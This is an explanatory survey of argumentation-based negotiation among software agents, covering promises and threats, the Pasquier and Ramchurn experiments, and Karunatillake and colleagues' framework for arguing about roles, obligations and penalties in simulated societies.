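Threats and promises change what the hearer stands to gain or lose. Suppose a shop asks a carrier to send a van at six in the morning, which would cost the carrier £20. If the shop promises an extra order worth £30 to the carrier, the carrier gains £10 by agreeing. If the shop instead threatens to cancel a contract worth £50, the carrier loses £20 by agreeing and £50 by refusing. In both cases the carrier has to believe the shop would do what it says.

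A promise and a threat can have the same logical form. In a model by Sarit Kraus and colleagues, an agent can ask another to do something and say what it will do if the other complies. Rahwan and colleagues point out that this is a promise if the hearer wants the second action and a threat if it does not, and the message doesn't show which. To distinguish the two, Carles Sierra and colleagues gave their agents separate locutions for promising and threatening. They also let agents weigh an argument by the authority that the sender's role gives it.

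Kraus and colleagues identified five types of argument, which Parsons and colleagues list as threats, rewards, and appeals to precedent, to prevailing practice and to self-interest. The appeals are harder to classify than the threats and rewards. An agent that appeals to the hearer's self-interest claims that the requested action would already benefit the hearer. If the appeal works, it changes the hearer's belief about the payoffs but not the payoffs themselves.

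The hearer also needs a way to decide whether an argument is good enough. In Kraus and colleagues' model, the hearer checks whether the request conflicts with its own intentions, scores how convincing the argument is, and compares the value of accepting with that of refusing. For example, an appeal to a past promise scores one if the hearer believes it made the promise and zero otherwise. Rahwan and colleagues found it unclear how the model combines the three results into a decision.

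### What an arguing agent needs

According to the survey, any negotiating agent must be able to interpret incoming messages, evaluate proposals, generate its own proposals and put them into messages. An ABN agent needs three further abilities:

- It must evaluate incoming arguments and update its beliefs, goals or preferences.
- It must generate arguments that it could send.
- It must choose which of them to send, if any.

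Arguing also makes a record of past proposals more useful, since a new argument may lead an agent to accept an offer it refused earlier. Outside the agents, the designer has to supply a protocol, a language that can express reasons as well as offers, and often commitment stores.

Evaluating an argument in a negotiation takes more than checking its logic, because two agents can agree on the facts and still want different things, as with the six o'clock delivery in PARMA. Even facts may fail to persuade. Rahwan and colleagues describe travellers who avoid an airline because they believe it is unsafe, although its safety record is better than its competitors'. If the airline's marketers ignore that belief, they may lose those customers.

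Choosing an argument can also be hard. An agent that wants a quick decision may have both a good reason and an effective threat available, and using either could affect how the other side treats it later.

### How much does explaining help?

Pasquier and colleagues tested interest-based negotiation in a large simulation. In the fullest version, two agents each had a goal and four possible plans for reaching it, which could require the other agent's resources. Each resource had a random value to its owner, between 50 and 500. The other agent misjudged those values by a fixed percentage, which ranged from 70% too low to 70% too high in steps of five points.

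The researchers generated 100 scenarios for every combination of the two agents' errors and ran each scenario twice, which gave 168,200 negotiations per experiment. In one run the agents could only bargain. They conceded gradually, and if they failed to agree, they switched to their next cheapest plans.

In the other run, the agents bargained first, but if that failed, each could ask why the other wanted the resources. The other agent named the goal the resources served. If the questioner knew a plan it believed was cheaper, it suggested that plan, and if it knew several, it started with the one it expected to profit from most. The other agent adjusted its estimates until the suggested plan looked slightly cheaper than its own, and bargaining resumed.

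| Setting | Whose goals | Extra goals reached per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller, all errors | Buyer | 2.2 |
| Buyer and seller, buyer's estimates too low | Buyer | 4.3 |
| Buyer and seller, buyer's estimates too high | Buyer | 0 |
| Both have goals, only one can suggest plans | Agent that receives suggestions | 4.2 |
| Both have goals, only one can suggest plans | Agent that makes suggestions | 0.2 |
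| Both have goals, both can suggest plans | Both agents together | 8.1 |

The gains are real but small. Two agents have 200 goals between them in 100 scenarios, so 8.1 extra goals amount to about four percentage points. The results are highly statistically significant, but with samples this large even a small effect would be highly significant.

The averages include many cases in which explanation was not needed. When a buyer overestimates what the seller's resources are worth, its first offer is generous and the seller accepts it. Explanation helps when low estimates leave no price that suits both sides. Pasquier and colleagues argue that this part of the result does not depend on their bargaining strategy, because no strategy can find a suitable price when there is none.

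Pasquier and colleagues also report a gain of 13.4 goals for buyers when both agents' estimates are too low. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average gain of 4.3 for all buyers whose estimates are too low. For both to be right, explanation would have to make buyers worse off when the seller's estimates are too high, and they found no such losses between buyers and sellers.

Explanation also improved some deals that bargaining alone would have reached. When both agents had goals and could suggest plans, the combined cost of their final plans was 67.6 lower on average. That saving is modest, given that a single resource can be worth up to 500.

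Explanation sometimes made the outcome worse. Suppose two agents would have agreed once both had reached their third plans, but a suggestion makes one jump to its third plan while the other is still on its second. By the time the first agent has tried its remaining plans, the other has run out, and they never bargain over the pair that would have worked. When only one agent could make suggestions, that agent lost 1.8 goals per 100 scenarios in the cases where its own estimates were too high and the other's too low. In rare cases an agent's revised estimates cycled, so the programmers made the agents detect this and return to plain bargaining.

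Agents that explained themselves sent more messages, but private computation was the greater burden. Pasquier and colleagues call it the bottleneck of the system. Their agents list every possible plan, and thirty goals with two ways of meeting each already give about a billion combinations. The offer-only agents generate the same list, so this computation comes from planning rather than talking. A low message count would not reveal it for either kind of agent.

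The experiment is also narrower than the picture-and-mirror example. From the start, both agents knew every way to reach every goal, so an explanation could correct only mistakes about value. An agent that learns a new method from another might gain more, but the simulation did not test this.

### Promises between agents that meet again

*Multi-Agent Negotiation Using Trust and Persuasion* (Ramchurn, 2005) studied promises of reward between agents that negotiate repeatedly. In the experiments, each encounter consisted of two negotiation games. An agent could demand more in the first game and promise a concession in the second, or concede in the first and ask for a concession in return in the second.

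For instance, an early delivery this week might be worth £50 to a shop and cost its carrier £30. If they can discuss only this week's slot, and no money can change hands, the carrier will refuse. But if they can also discuss next week, the shop could in return accept a slot then that costs it £10 and saves the carrier £40. Over the two weeks, the shop gains £40 and the carrier £10.

Promises of rewards were meant to help agents reach agreement sooner and explore more of the possible deals. Ramchurn compared agents that used them with agents that did not, measuring how many offers they made, how often they reached agreement and how much they gained. Further experiments varied how much each agent aimed to get and how heavily it discounted the future. In the foreword, Sierra and Nicholas Jennings present the experiments as favouring the new strategies over traditional ones.

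It is less clear that such gains come from argument. A promised reward is close to an offer that covers more items, and agents that could bargain over both weeks at once might reach the same deal by exchanging offers. The buyer that needed to get to Sydney is a better case for ABN, because no offer of cars would have corrected its mistake about air fares.

### Why would a selfish agent tell the truth?

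The agents in Pasquier and colleagues' simulation believed each other's advice, and the mirror agent believed the picture agent's. A dishonest picture agent could have invented a method that doesn't work, taken the nail and left the mirror agent unable to hang its mirror. The mirror agent could also have lied about having a mirror so that it could keep the nail.

An honest agent may still do better by not revealing its goals. Suppose the seller earns more from a flight than from a car. If the buyer says at the outset that it wants to reach Sydney, the seller has a reason to hide its cars or raise its lowest price for them. Pasquier and colleagues conclude that agents should not reveal their goals until bargaining has failed, and their simulated agents followed this rule. Even then, revealing a goal may mostly benefit the other side. If $250 was the most the buyer would have paid to reach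 Sydney by any means, the seller took the entire gain from the deal.

Pasquier and colleagues could not prove that their agents have no incentive to cheat. They found no case in which an agent could easily work out a lie that would benefit it, and they suggest that the complexity that prevented a proof would also hinder a liar. This is weak protection, because a designer could run thousands of simulated negotiations in advance and keep whichever lies worked.

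Checking claims is a better defence, and some claims are easy to check. The seller backed its claim about cheap flights by selling a ticket at that price, so the buyer risked little by believing it. The mirror agent could have asked to hang the mirror first and hand over the nail afterwards. Goals are much harder to check. The seller cannot tell whether there is a conference in Sydney, for the same reason that an inspector cannot tell whether an agent believes what it says.

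Penalties can discourage agents from breaking promises. A public commitment store prevents an agent from denying that it made a promise, and in Sierra and colleagues' language the agents can negotiate a cancellation penalty along with price and quality. Punishing a false statement is harder, because somebody has to show that it was false. Game theorists can design rules under which honesty is every agent's best strategy, but only in restricted cases and for perfectly rational agents, which brings back assumptions that argumentation-based negotiation was supposed to relax.

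Agents that expect to meet again have a further reason to be honest. Ramchurn also built a trust model in which an agent uses its own experience and a partner's reputation to estimate how far that partner is likely to depart from an agreement. The agent can then avoid the partner or limit future agreements with it. Debenham and Sierra, in *Agent-Based Negotiation in Uncertain Environments*, go further and treat the exchange of private information as how agents build a relationship. Their agents consider how close and how fair the relationship is, as well as what they need from the current deal. An agent that plans to leave after one large deal has little to lose under either system. Both systems are likely to work better against broken promises than against false reasons, because a partner will notice a missing delivery but may never learn that the conference was invented.

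## How can agents argue about roles and obligations?

The agents that negotiated over cars, flights and nails had no obligations to each other until they made a deal. In an agent society, many obligations exist before any negotiation starts. For example, a student owes a supervisor a thesis whether or not the two have discussed it. An agent may therefore refuse a request because it owes the same hours to somebody else, or because it doesn't know it is obliged to comply.

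Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009), in *Dialogue games that agents play within a society*, built a framework for arguing about obligations. They objected that most earlier work on argumentation-based negotiation studied two agents and then generalised to larger groups, which leaves out the roles and relationships that influence what agents in a society do. They also objected that the earlier work concentrated on proving that models were sound and complete (roughly, that they give only correct results and miss none), and paid little attention to how much computation they needed.

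Karunatillake and colleagues call their framework "computationally tractable" in the practical sense that programmers can implement it. They measured its cost in simulations by counting messages, but did not prove a polynomial bound on the computation.

### Commitments from one party to another

The framework's basic unit is the social commitment. Singh recalls in *Commitments in multiagent systems* that artificial intelligence researchers first used "commitment" for a single agent's attachment to a belief or a plan. Planning programs of the 1970s made as few commitments as possible, to keep options open. When researchers turned to groups of agents in the 1980s, they tried to explain a group's commitments through mutual beliefs, in which each agent believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on indefinitely.

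Singh distinguished this psychological kind of commitment from a social kind, which one party owes to another. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi drew the same distinction, arguing that social relationships do not reduce to mental attitudes. For example, a team member can have commitments to the team without knowing who else is in it, and so without sharing mutual beliefs with them.

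Castelfranchi's 1995 definition of a commitment has four parts: a debtor, a creditor, the action the debtor owes the creditor, and a witness. The creditor has the right to demand the action, to ask why the debtor has not performed it and, in some cases, to claim compensation. Karunatillake and colleagues leave out the witness for simplicity, as Castelfranchi did in later work. This removes the only party who could settle a dispute over whether the commitment exists.

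The creditor need not be the one who benefits. In Singh's example, a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer, so the merchant is the creditor even though the customer gets the parcel. A debtor can delegate a commitment to a new debtor or cancel it, and a creditor can assign it to a new creditor or release the debtor from it. Singh calls commitments to act *practical* and commitments to the truth of a claim *dialectical*. This is the same distinction as the one between a social commitment and a statement in a commitment store.

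### From a role to an obligation

Karunatillake and colleagues extend social commitments from individual agents to roles. Their main example has two agents: Andy, who acts the role of a PhD student, and Ben, who acts the role of supervisor. The reasoning takes four steps:

1. Andy acts the role of student, and Ben acts the role of supervisor.
2. Both roles belong to the student–supervisor relationship.
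3. The relationship carries a social commitment, by which the student has to give the supervisor a thesis on time.
4. Andy therefore has an obligation to produce the thesis, and Ben has a right to demand it. Each comes with a *degree of influence*, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the commitment binds.

A relationship can include several commitments, in either direction. Ben, as supervisor, also has to review the thesis, and in that commitment he is the debtor and Andy is the creditor.

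In the formal version, *a* and *b* are agents, *r* and *s* are the debtor's and creditor's roles, *p* is the relationship, *θ* is the action and *f* is the degree of influence. SC(*r* ⇒ *s*, *θ*, *f*) stands for a social commitment of *r* to *s*, O for an obligation and R for a right. The symbol ∧ means "and", → means "implies", and ↔ means that each side implies the other.

| | Formula | Meaning |
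|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoleOf(*r*, *p*) ∧ RoleOf(*s*, *p*) ∧ AssocWith(SC, *p*) ∧ DebtorOf(*r*, SC) ∧ CreditorOf(*s*, SC) ∧ ActionOf(*θ*, SC) ∧ InfluenceOf(*f*, SC) ↔ SC(*r* ⇒ *s*, *θ*, *f*) | What it takes for a relationship to commit one role to another |
| 2 | SC(*x* ⇒ *y*, *θ*, *f*) → O(*x* ⇒ *y*, *θ*, *f*⁻) ∧ R(*y* ⇒ *x*, *θ*, *f*⁺) | A commitment gives the debtor an obligation and the creditor a right, whether *x* and *y* are roles or agents |
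| 3 | Act(*a*, *r*) ∧ SC(*r* ⇒ *s*, *θ*, *f*) → SC(*a* ⇒ *s*, *θ*, *f*) | An agent in the debtor's role takes on the commitment |
| 4 | Act(*b*, *s*) ∧ SC(*r* ⇒ *s*, *θ*, *f*) → SC(*r* ⇒ *b*, *θ*, *f*) | An agent in the creditor's role becomes a creditor |
| 5 | Act(*a*, *r*) ∧ SC(*r* ⇒ *s*, *θ*, *f*) → O(*a* ⇒ *s*, *θ*, *f*⁻) | The agent in the debtor's role has the obligation (from 2 and 3) |
| 6 | Act(*b*, *s*) ∧ SC(*r* ⇒ *s*, *θ*, *f*) → R(*b* ⇒ *r*, *θ*, *f*⁺) | The agent in the creditor's role has the right (from 2 and 4) |

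The minus sign marks the party under influence, and the plus sign marks the party that exerts it.

Formula 5 gives Andy an obligation to the supervisor's role, not to Ben. This is deliberate, because a student whose department has not yet appointed a supervisor still has to write a thesis. But the formulas do not record which student has which supervisor. If a department has two students and two supervisors, formula 6 gives each supervisor a right against the student role, not against a particular student. To keep the pairs apart, a designer has to define separate roles for each pair.

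In legal theory, an obligation and the matching right imply each other, so a single entry could represent both. Karunatillake and colleagues keep them separate because agents may know about one and not the other. For example, Cindy knows that she has the right to demand some programming work from another agent, Andy, but he may not know that he owes it because nobody told him that she had become manager of his project.

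The degree of influence lets agents break commitments. Castelfranchi held that an honest agent always intends to do what it has committed to do. Karunatillake and colleagues disagree, because two obligations can fall at the same time, or an obligation can conflict with something the agent would rather do, and the agent then has to choose between them.

### Reading arguments off the schema

An agent can also use the four steps to find points to argue about, since another agent could be mistaken about any of them. Suppose Andy has time for only one task. Ben wants a journal paper, Cindy wants some software integrated, and Andy has chosen the software. Ben can try to correct Andy's reasons or make the paper the better option.

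| Method | What the agent can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute a premise (an undercut) | Who acts which role, which roles and commitments belong to the relationship, the action, or the degree of influence | Ben tells Andy that Cindy no longer manages the project |
| Point out a missing premise (a rebuttal) | The same items, or a whole obligation or right that the other agent has overlooked | Ben tells Andy that a student owes the supervisor a journal paper |
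| Point out a conflict (a rebuttal) | Two obligations, two rights or two actions that clash | Andy replies that he cannot do both tasks at once |
| Trade | Obligations, rights, or the relationship itself | Ben offers to give up a conference paper that Andy owes him next summer |

Karunatillake and colleagues list eight premises that an agent can dispute and ten that it can point out. Agents can also propose trades, such as promising to take on a new obligation, threatening not to honour an existing one, or promising not to exercise a right. Some trades involve third parties. For example, an agent can offer to honour an obligation to one agent if the hearer will exercise its rights over another. An agent can also threaten to end its relationship with the hearer, or to get another agent to end its own.

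Atkinson and colleagues used the same technique in PARMA, whose template covers goals and values, so an agent can argue that an action isn't worth doing. In the influence schema, an agent can dispute whether an obligation exists and how strong it is, but not whether it is fair, because the schema has no premise about fairness.

### A language in two layers

The *domain language* describes the society and what agents do in it. Seven of its nine predicates come from the schema: Act, RoleOf, AssocWith, DebtorOf, CreditorOf, ActionOf and InfluenceOf. The other two are *do*, for an agent performing an action, and *Conflict*, for two actions that clash. Agents can also perform two special actions, *adopt* and *drop*, on an obligation, a right or a relationship. They can negate sentences and join them with "and".

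This vocabulary of nine predicates can't express some natural arguments. For example, Karunatillake and colleagues suggest that Ben might tell Andy that a journal paper would make the thesis easier to defend. Ben has no predicate for saying that one action makes another easier, so he could only assert that the journal paper has a high degree of influence, without giving the reason.

The *communication language* has seven locutions, which carry sentences of the domain language. A designer can reuse the locutions for a different subject by replacing the domain language. *Arguing and Negotiating in the Presence of Social Influences*, an earlier and shorter account of the framework by Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues, sets out the rules for each locution. Both agents' commitment stores record every message, and some messages have further effects.

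| Locution | Use | Permitted next moves | Further effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Dialogue | To start or join the dialogue | Open-Dialogue, Propose | None |
| Propose | To request an action and offer another in return | Accept, Reject | The hearer notes that the proposer needs the first action and can perform the second |
| Accept | To agree to the exchange | Close-Dialogue | Both stores gain both actions; the proposer notes that the other agent can do its part |
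| Reject | To refuse the exchange | Challenge, a new Propose, Close-Dialogue | None |
| Challenge | To ask for the reason behind a rejection or an assertion, or for the right to ask | Assert, Challenge | None |
| Assert | To state or deny something in the domain language | A new Propose, Accept, an opposing Assert, Challenge, Close-Dialogue | None |
| Close-Dialogue | To leave | Close-Dialogue | None |

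The locutions come partly from Mackenzie's game DC, where silence counts as consent. In this framework, a hearer that says nothing has not agreed to anything, because both stores record only that the speaker made the assertion. An acceptance puts the two promised actions into both stores, so each store contains both a record of the talk and a list of social commitments. In *Argumentation–Based Negotiation in a Social Context*, a doctoral thesis on the same framework, Karunatillake (2006) counts it as an advantage that a program can treat promises made in negotiation the same way as obligations from roles.

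A proposal has two parts, a request and a reward, and either can be empty. A proposal with no reward is a demand or a plea, and one with no request is a gift. Promises and threats don't have separate locutions, so they can look alike, as in Kraus and colleagues' model.

An agent can also challenge another agent's right to challenge it. If Ben asks why Andy has refused, Andy can ask what right Ben has to an explanation, and Ben can then ask what right Andy has to an answer. Karunatillake and colleagues stop the regress there, at two levels.

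### Six stages and seventeen decisions

Each dialogue is between two agents, a proponent that wants something done and a respondent that is asked to do it. The dialogue has six stages. The agents open the dialogue, recognise that they have a conflict, diagnose its cause, manage it by arguing and negotiating, reach an agreement or agree to disagree, and close the dialogue. The middle four stages correspond to those in pragma-dialectics, a theory of how people should conduct a critical discussion.

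The protocol leaves the agents with choices, and Karunatillake and colleagues define a set of decision functions for making them. The proponent has eleven:

- One recognises that the agent needs another's help.
- Three generate possible proposals, rank them and select the next one to send.
- One decides, after a rejection, whether to ask for the reason, try another proposal or give up.
- Four handle arguments: they evaluate both sides' justifications, find reasons for the agent's own claims, update its knowledge and look for counter-arguments.
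- Two end a challenge and end the dialogue.

The respondent has six functions: deciding whether to take part, evaluating proposals, finding reasons for its decisions and claims, considering the premises it receives, looking for counter-arguments, and leaving when the proponent does. Thirty-one transition rules connect all seventeen functions to the locutions, in the same style as the operational semantics for McBurney and colleagues' car-buying protocol.

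Two cost-benefit tests determine which deals are possible. The proponent sends a proposal only if it can perform the reward and if

benefit to the proponent of the requested action > cost to the proponent of the reward.

The respondent accepts only if it can perform the requested action and if

benefit to the respondent of the reward > cost to the respondent of the requested action.

For example, suppose Ben wants Andy to write a journal paper that is worth 100 to Ben. In return, Ben could offer to proofread a job application for Andy (a loss to Ben of 20), take over a week of Andy's teaching (60) or pay for a research trip (120). Ben rules out the trip because he would lose more than he gains from the paper. He offers the proofreading first, since the ranking function puts rewards with the smallest loss first. Andy would lose 50 by writing the paper and gain only 30 from the proofreading,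 so he rejects the offer. Ben then offers the week of teaching, which is worth 70 to Andy, and Andy accepts.

Neither test includes the degree of influence. In their simulations, Karunatillake and colleagues represented it as a financial penalty that an agent must pay to break a commitment. A respondent adds the penalty it would avoid to the benefit of complying. If Andy would have to pay 40 for not writing the paper, the proofreading is enough, because 30 plus 40 is more than 50. This follows work by Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser on *levelled commitments*, which an agent can leave by paying a set price.

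The tests fit promises better than threats. When an agent threatens to end a relationship if the hearer does something, the framework represents the threat as a proposal to end the relationship in exchange for the unwanted action. An agent that applied the first test literally would never send that message, because it gains nothing from the action it supposedly requests. A designer could avoid the problem by rewriting the threat as an offer to continue the relationship if the hearer refrains.

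### How Ben changes Andy's mind

Karunatillake and colleagues illustrate the whole framework with an eighteen-move dialogue. Andy owes Ben a conference paper and a journal paper, but has time for only one and has chosen the conference paper. Ben wants to submit the journal paper before an important deadline. Ben is the proponent and makes the odd-numbered moves.

- **Opening (moves 1–2):** Ben opens the dialogue, and Andy joins.
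- **Conflict recognition (3–4):** Ben proposes that Andy write the journal paper and offers nothing in return. Andy rejects this.
- **Conflict diagnosis (5–6):** Ben challenges the rejection. Andy asserts that writing the journal paper conflicts with writing the conference paper.
- **Conflict management (7–15):** Ben asserts that Andy has an obligation to his supervisor to write the journal paper, and that Ben is the supervisor (7). Andy asserts that he has an obligation to his supervisor to write the conference paper too (8). Ben proposes that Andy write the journal paper and not the conference paper (9), Andy rejects this (10), and Ben challenges the rejection (11). Andy asserts that the obligation to write the conference paper has the higher degree of influence (12). Ben denies this, asserts the opposite and adds that he is Andy's supervisor (13). Andy agrees (14), and Ben repeats the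 proposal (15).
- **Agreement (16):** Andy accepts.
- **Closing (17–18):** Ben closes the dialogue, and so does Andy.

Ben never offers a reward, so the argument alone changes the outcome. The agents point out a conflict in move 6 and an obligation in each of moves 7 and 8, and they dispute a premise in move 13. Move 13 is the one that matters, because if Andy had put the influence of the conference paper at 0.6 and the journal paper at 0.4, correcting the journal paper's figure to 0.8 would reverse the choice.

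Agents do much of their work between messages. Between moves 8 and 9, for example, Ben goes through six transitions, and only the last produces a message. He finds Andy's justification valid, adds it to his knowledge, looks for a counter-argument without success, ends the challenge, decides to keep negotiating and selects the next proposal.

The dialogue is less convincing as a piece of reasoning. Ben is the creditor of both obligations, so he could release Andy from writing the conference paper by dropping his right, which the domain language allows. He comes close to this in move 9, when he asks Andy not to write the conference paper. Andy still refuses because of his duty to Ben to write it.

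The dialogue would be a better test if Andy owed the second paper to Cindy, because Ben could not release him from that obligation and would have to show that the journal paper matters more. In move 13, Ben supports that claim only by citing his own role. In Karunatillake and colleagues' earlier, twelve-move version, he appeals instead to his "expert opinion", but the formal message contains only the claim that one degree of influence is higher than the other. An agent that doubted Ben's expertise could challenge only the claim itself.

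The framework treats a degree of influence as a fact about the society, which agents may know or get wrong. That makes sense when the figure is a penalty in a contract. But there may be no correct figure if Ben and Cindy disagree about priorities.

### What keeps the cost down

Karunatillake and colleagues kept the framework simple enough to simulate with 30 agents, and they are open about several of the compromises this took.

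The agents reason about actions and commitments, not about how roles change each other's beliefs, desires and intentions. Karunatillake and colleagues argue that this loses little generality, because changing a belief can count as two actions, dropping the old belief and adopting the new one. But they acknowledge that their model is worse at describing how a commitment affects an agent's deliberation, and at handling systems in which agents' internal states are private. The second limitation applies to most systems whose agents have different owners, but the damage is limited because the messages refer only to roles, commitments and actions.

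Although the society has many agents, each dialogue is between only two. This keeps the protocol small, since agents don't have to work out who speaks next or what a third party has conceded. But Andy, Ben and Cindy cannot meet to settle how Andy should spend the week. Ben can persuade Andy to write the paper, and Cindy can then open a separate dialogue and try to win Andy back. The framework addresses the complaint about two-agent research by making the society part of what agents argue about, but each conversation still has only two participants.

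The fixed schema makes arguments easier to find, because an agent checks a known list of premises instead of searching for anything that might persuade. It also makes them easier to evaluate, because only a few types of claim can appear. But the agents can use only standard arguments about roles. Karunatillake and colleagues note that such arguments should work on a typical member of the society but may fail with an unusual one, and suggest that agents could learn which arguments work on whom.

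The framework also needs little computation partly because it doesn't specify how to weigh conflicting evidence. To evaluate a justification, an agent must decide whether each premise is true, and two agents in a dispute may have evidence on both sides. The simulations used a simple function that returned "true" or "false" for each premise, in place of a real system for working out which arguments survive. An agent that had to judge the evidence for itself could need far more time between messages.

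The agents also never deliberately deceive each other. Ben never invents an obligation, and an agent that breaks a commitment it knows about always pays the penalty. This assumption makes ignorance easier to study, because every disagreement about the facts is then an honest mistake that argument can correct. But it excludes false reasons, which are a serious problem here because an agent could gain by inventing a prior obligation to somebody outside the conversation.

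### Other models of social influence

The main predecessor is *On social commitment, roles and preferred goals* (Cavedon and Sonenberg, 1998), which models how an agent's roles affect the priority it gives to its goals. An agent that takes on a role acquires the role's goals and has to balance them against those from its other relationships and against its own preferences. The degree of influence comes from this model.

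Karunatillake and colleagues changed Cavedon and Sonenberg's model in two ways. They replaced goals with actions, because a goal is part of an agent's internal state and an action usually is not. They also dropped the rule that if an agent fills one role in a relationship, other agents must fill all the other known roles. Under that rule, a student could not be in the relationship before the department had appointed a supervisor. The drawback of these changes is that Andy can explain that he owes Ben a paper, but not what the paper is for. In the original model, an agent at least has a goal it could refer to.

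Karunatillake compares several fuller models. One, by Pietro Panzarasa and colleagues, assigns each role its own beliefs, desires, goals and intentions. An agent in that role comes under pressure to adopt them, and the model includes rules for keeping the result consistent. Karunatillake objects that the model doesn't explain why or when an agent would give in to the pressure.

Other models use *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission. Maria Fasli used it to explain why agents follow their roles. A role brings commitments, which bring obligations. But in Fasli's model, an agent automatically intends to fulfil every obligation it has. Andy therefore intends to fulfil both obligations, despite having only one free afternoon. Ben has nothing to argue about because the model has no step at which Andy chooses between them.

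Frank Dignum and colleagues included that choice in a model called B-DOING. Their agents have their own desires, norms that represent what the society wants, and obligations that represent what other agents want. Each agent has a preference ordering for each of the three and deliberates before it forms an intention. This is closer than a single number to how people handle competing duties. An agent could, for instance, have a reason to keep a promise to a colleague whatever the penalty.

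Karunatillake chose penalties anyway, because agents in the thesis's large simulated societies had to make such choices with little computation. The decision was based on engineering judgement rather than a proof that the fuller models are harder to compute. The state of deontic logic in 2009 gives it some support. Deontic logicians had long struggled to model agents that have to break one duty to fulfil another, such as a soldier with a duty to kill and a moral obligation not to. Some logics allow the conflict or treat each obligation as provisional, and others rank the obligations by preference. Karunatillake and colleagues considered the agent models based on these logics incomplete and far from ready to implement.

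A designer can also avoid much of the argument by enforcing commitments centrally. In an *electronic institution*, a central authority controls which messages an agent may send, based on the agent's existing commitments. This can stop Andy from ignoring a duty, but Karunatillake points out that these systems do not address what should happen when two commitments conflict. If Andy owes papers to both Ben and Cindy and can write only one, an authority that enforces both commitments still needs a way to choose between them.

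## Does arguing help a simulated society?

Karunatillake and colleagues tested whether a whole society does better when its members can argue about obligations, as Ben did with Andy. They simulated a market in which agents buy services from each other. In many settings, the agents that argued earned more and sent fewer messages. How much they gained depended on what they already knew and on the simulation's assumptions, which made arguing unusually easy.

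### A market with obligations

The society had 30 agents, each with 20 to 30 actions to complete. Each action was assigned to a particular time slot and required a minimum level of one of three capabilities. Completing an action earned the agent an average of £1,000, with a standard deviation of £500. Every agent had all three capabilities, but at random levels between 0 and 1, so agents often had to hire a more capable agent. An agent could perform only one action per slot. If it had already sold the slot, it could cancel the sale by paying back the price plus 10%.

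A buyer made rising offers, starting at £1 and stopping £1 below the action's reward. An idle seller wanted more than £1,000. About half of all actions were worth less than that, so a buyer could never buy help with them using money alone.

Obligations could make up for a low offer. Each agent had randomly chosen roles, and the relationships between roles obliged agents to provide certain capabilities on request. A seller added the penalty for refusing, called the degree of influence, to the value of an offer.

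Karunatillake and colleagues illustrate this with three matrices for a society of three agents. The first matrix records which roles have a relationship. If the roles are A, B and C, then A has one with B, and B has one with C, but A and C have none. The second matrix gives the penalties for refusing to provide two capabilities, X and Y:

| | Role A refuses | Role B refuses | Role C refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
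| **Role A asks** | – | X: £200, Y: £0 | – |
| **Role B asks** | X: £400, Y: £100 | – | X: £200, Y: £600 |
| **Role C asks** | – | X: £700, Y: £200 | – |

The third matrix records which roles each agent acts. Agent 0 acts role A, agent 1 acts both B and C, and agent 2 acts B.

Suppose agent 2 needs capability Y for an action worth £700. It can offer agent 1 at most £699, which is too little. But agent 2 has role B and agent 1 has role C, so agent 1 would have to pay £600 for refusing. With that penalty, any offer above £400 is enough.

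The researchers studied the effects of ignorance by giving each agent a copy of the third matrix with some roles deleted. The share of missing knowledge ranged from 0 to 100%. An agent might not know another agent's role, or even one of its own, but it still knew what each role owed. The researchers ran each setting 30 times and measured the total number of messages and the society's total earnings, which equal the rewards for all completed actions because payments between agents cancel out.

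### A payment that looks wrong

If agent 1 doesn't know that agent 2 acts in role B, it will turn down £699 and then pay nothing when agent 2 claims the penalty. Agent 2 expected £600, so it can infer that they disagree about who owes what.

In the control society, the matter ended there. In the arguing society, agent 2 would ask agent 1 to justify the payment and then compare that justification with its own. The agents could dispute a false premise or point out a role that the other had overlooked. Agent 1 would learn that agent 2 plays role B and take this into account the next time agent 2 made an offer.

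Both societies earned less as more knowledge went missing, but earnings fell faster in the control society. In one setting with three roles, the arguing agents started with 60% of the information about roles and ended with about 90%, while the control agents stayed at 60%.

Arguing also reduced the number of messages. With half the knowledge missing, the control society sent an average of 335,424 negotiation messages and the arguing society 294,322, about 12% fewer. The arguments themselves added only about 0.2%. A short argument can save messages overall because an agent that learns of an obligation can use it in every later negotiation with the same partner.

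Both totals are still very large. With an average of 750 actions in the society, they work out to about 447 messages per action without arguing and 392 with it. Much of this traffic came from buyers slowly raising their offers, so there were many unnecessary messages that arguing could eliminate.

Arguing made no difference when agents knew every role, because they had nothing to correct. It also made no difference when they knew no roles. Those agents didn't know they had any rights, so no payment looked wrong to them, even when another agent had overlooked those rights.

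The benefit also shrank as the number of roles rose from 3 to 20. With many roles, arguing gave a significant advantage only when about 80 to 90% of the knowledge was missing. An agent that doesn't know about one obligation can usually appeal to another, so correcting a gap in its knowledge makes little difference. This is an awkward result for a framework designed for complex social structures.

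In another experiment, some arguments ended without a verdict and left the conflict unresolved. The arguing society's earnings fell as these failures became more common, but it still did better than the control society when 60% or 80% of arguments failed. These failures only left the agents as ignorant as before. The experiment did not include wrong verdicts, which could do more damage because an agent would carry the false belief into later negotiations.

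### When to ask why, and when to keep quiet

So far, the agents had argued only about penalties, after the negotiation had failed. Karunatillake and colleagues also let buyers ask why a seller had refused. Buyers asked after the first rejection in one version and only after the last in another.

The three arguing strategies earned about the same. But asking for a reason after the last rejection took fewer messages than arguing only about the penalty, and asking after the first rejection took the fewest. A seller might answer that it lacked the necessary skill, so the buyer could avoid it for similar work in future. Or it might name the price it wanted, so the buyer could go straight to that price or give up.

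Sellers lost almost nothing by telling buyers their lowest price, because buyers started at £1 and raised their offers gradually, so sellers got little more than their lowest price anyway. Revealing it is usually a bad idea, though, and in a market where sellers can hold out for more, they would have a reason to refuse to answer or to exaggerate.

The researchers then allowed agents to keep useful facts to themselves. Suppose Ben is Andy's supervisor, which gives him the right to receive Andy's thesis on time but obliges him to correct Andy's papers and provide financial aid. If the obligations outweigh the benefit of the right, Ben may prefer that Andy not find out about this role. Agents using this strategy revealed a role only if they expected to gain more from its rights than they would lose from its obligations.

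The society earned slightly less in total and sent more messages when agents withheld information in this way. The difference was larger when 70 to 90% of the knowledge was missing, and some of that knowledge never spread. These totals don't show whether a secretive agent would earn more than its open neighbours. If it would, self-interested agents might choose secrecy even though it makes the society poorer.

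### Trading one right for another

The last experiments let agents trade rights. An agent could ask for a higher penalty on a right it needed, and in return accept a lower penalty on a right it could do without.

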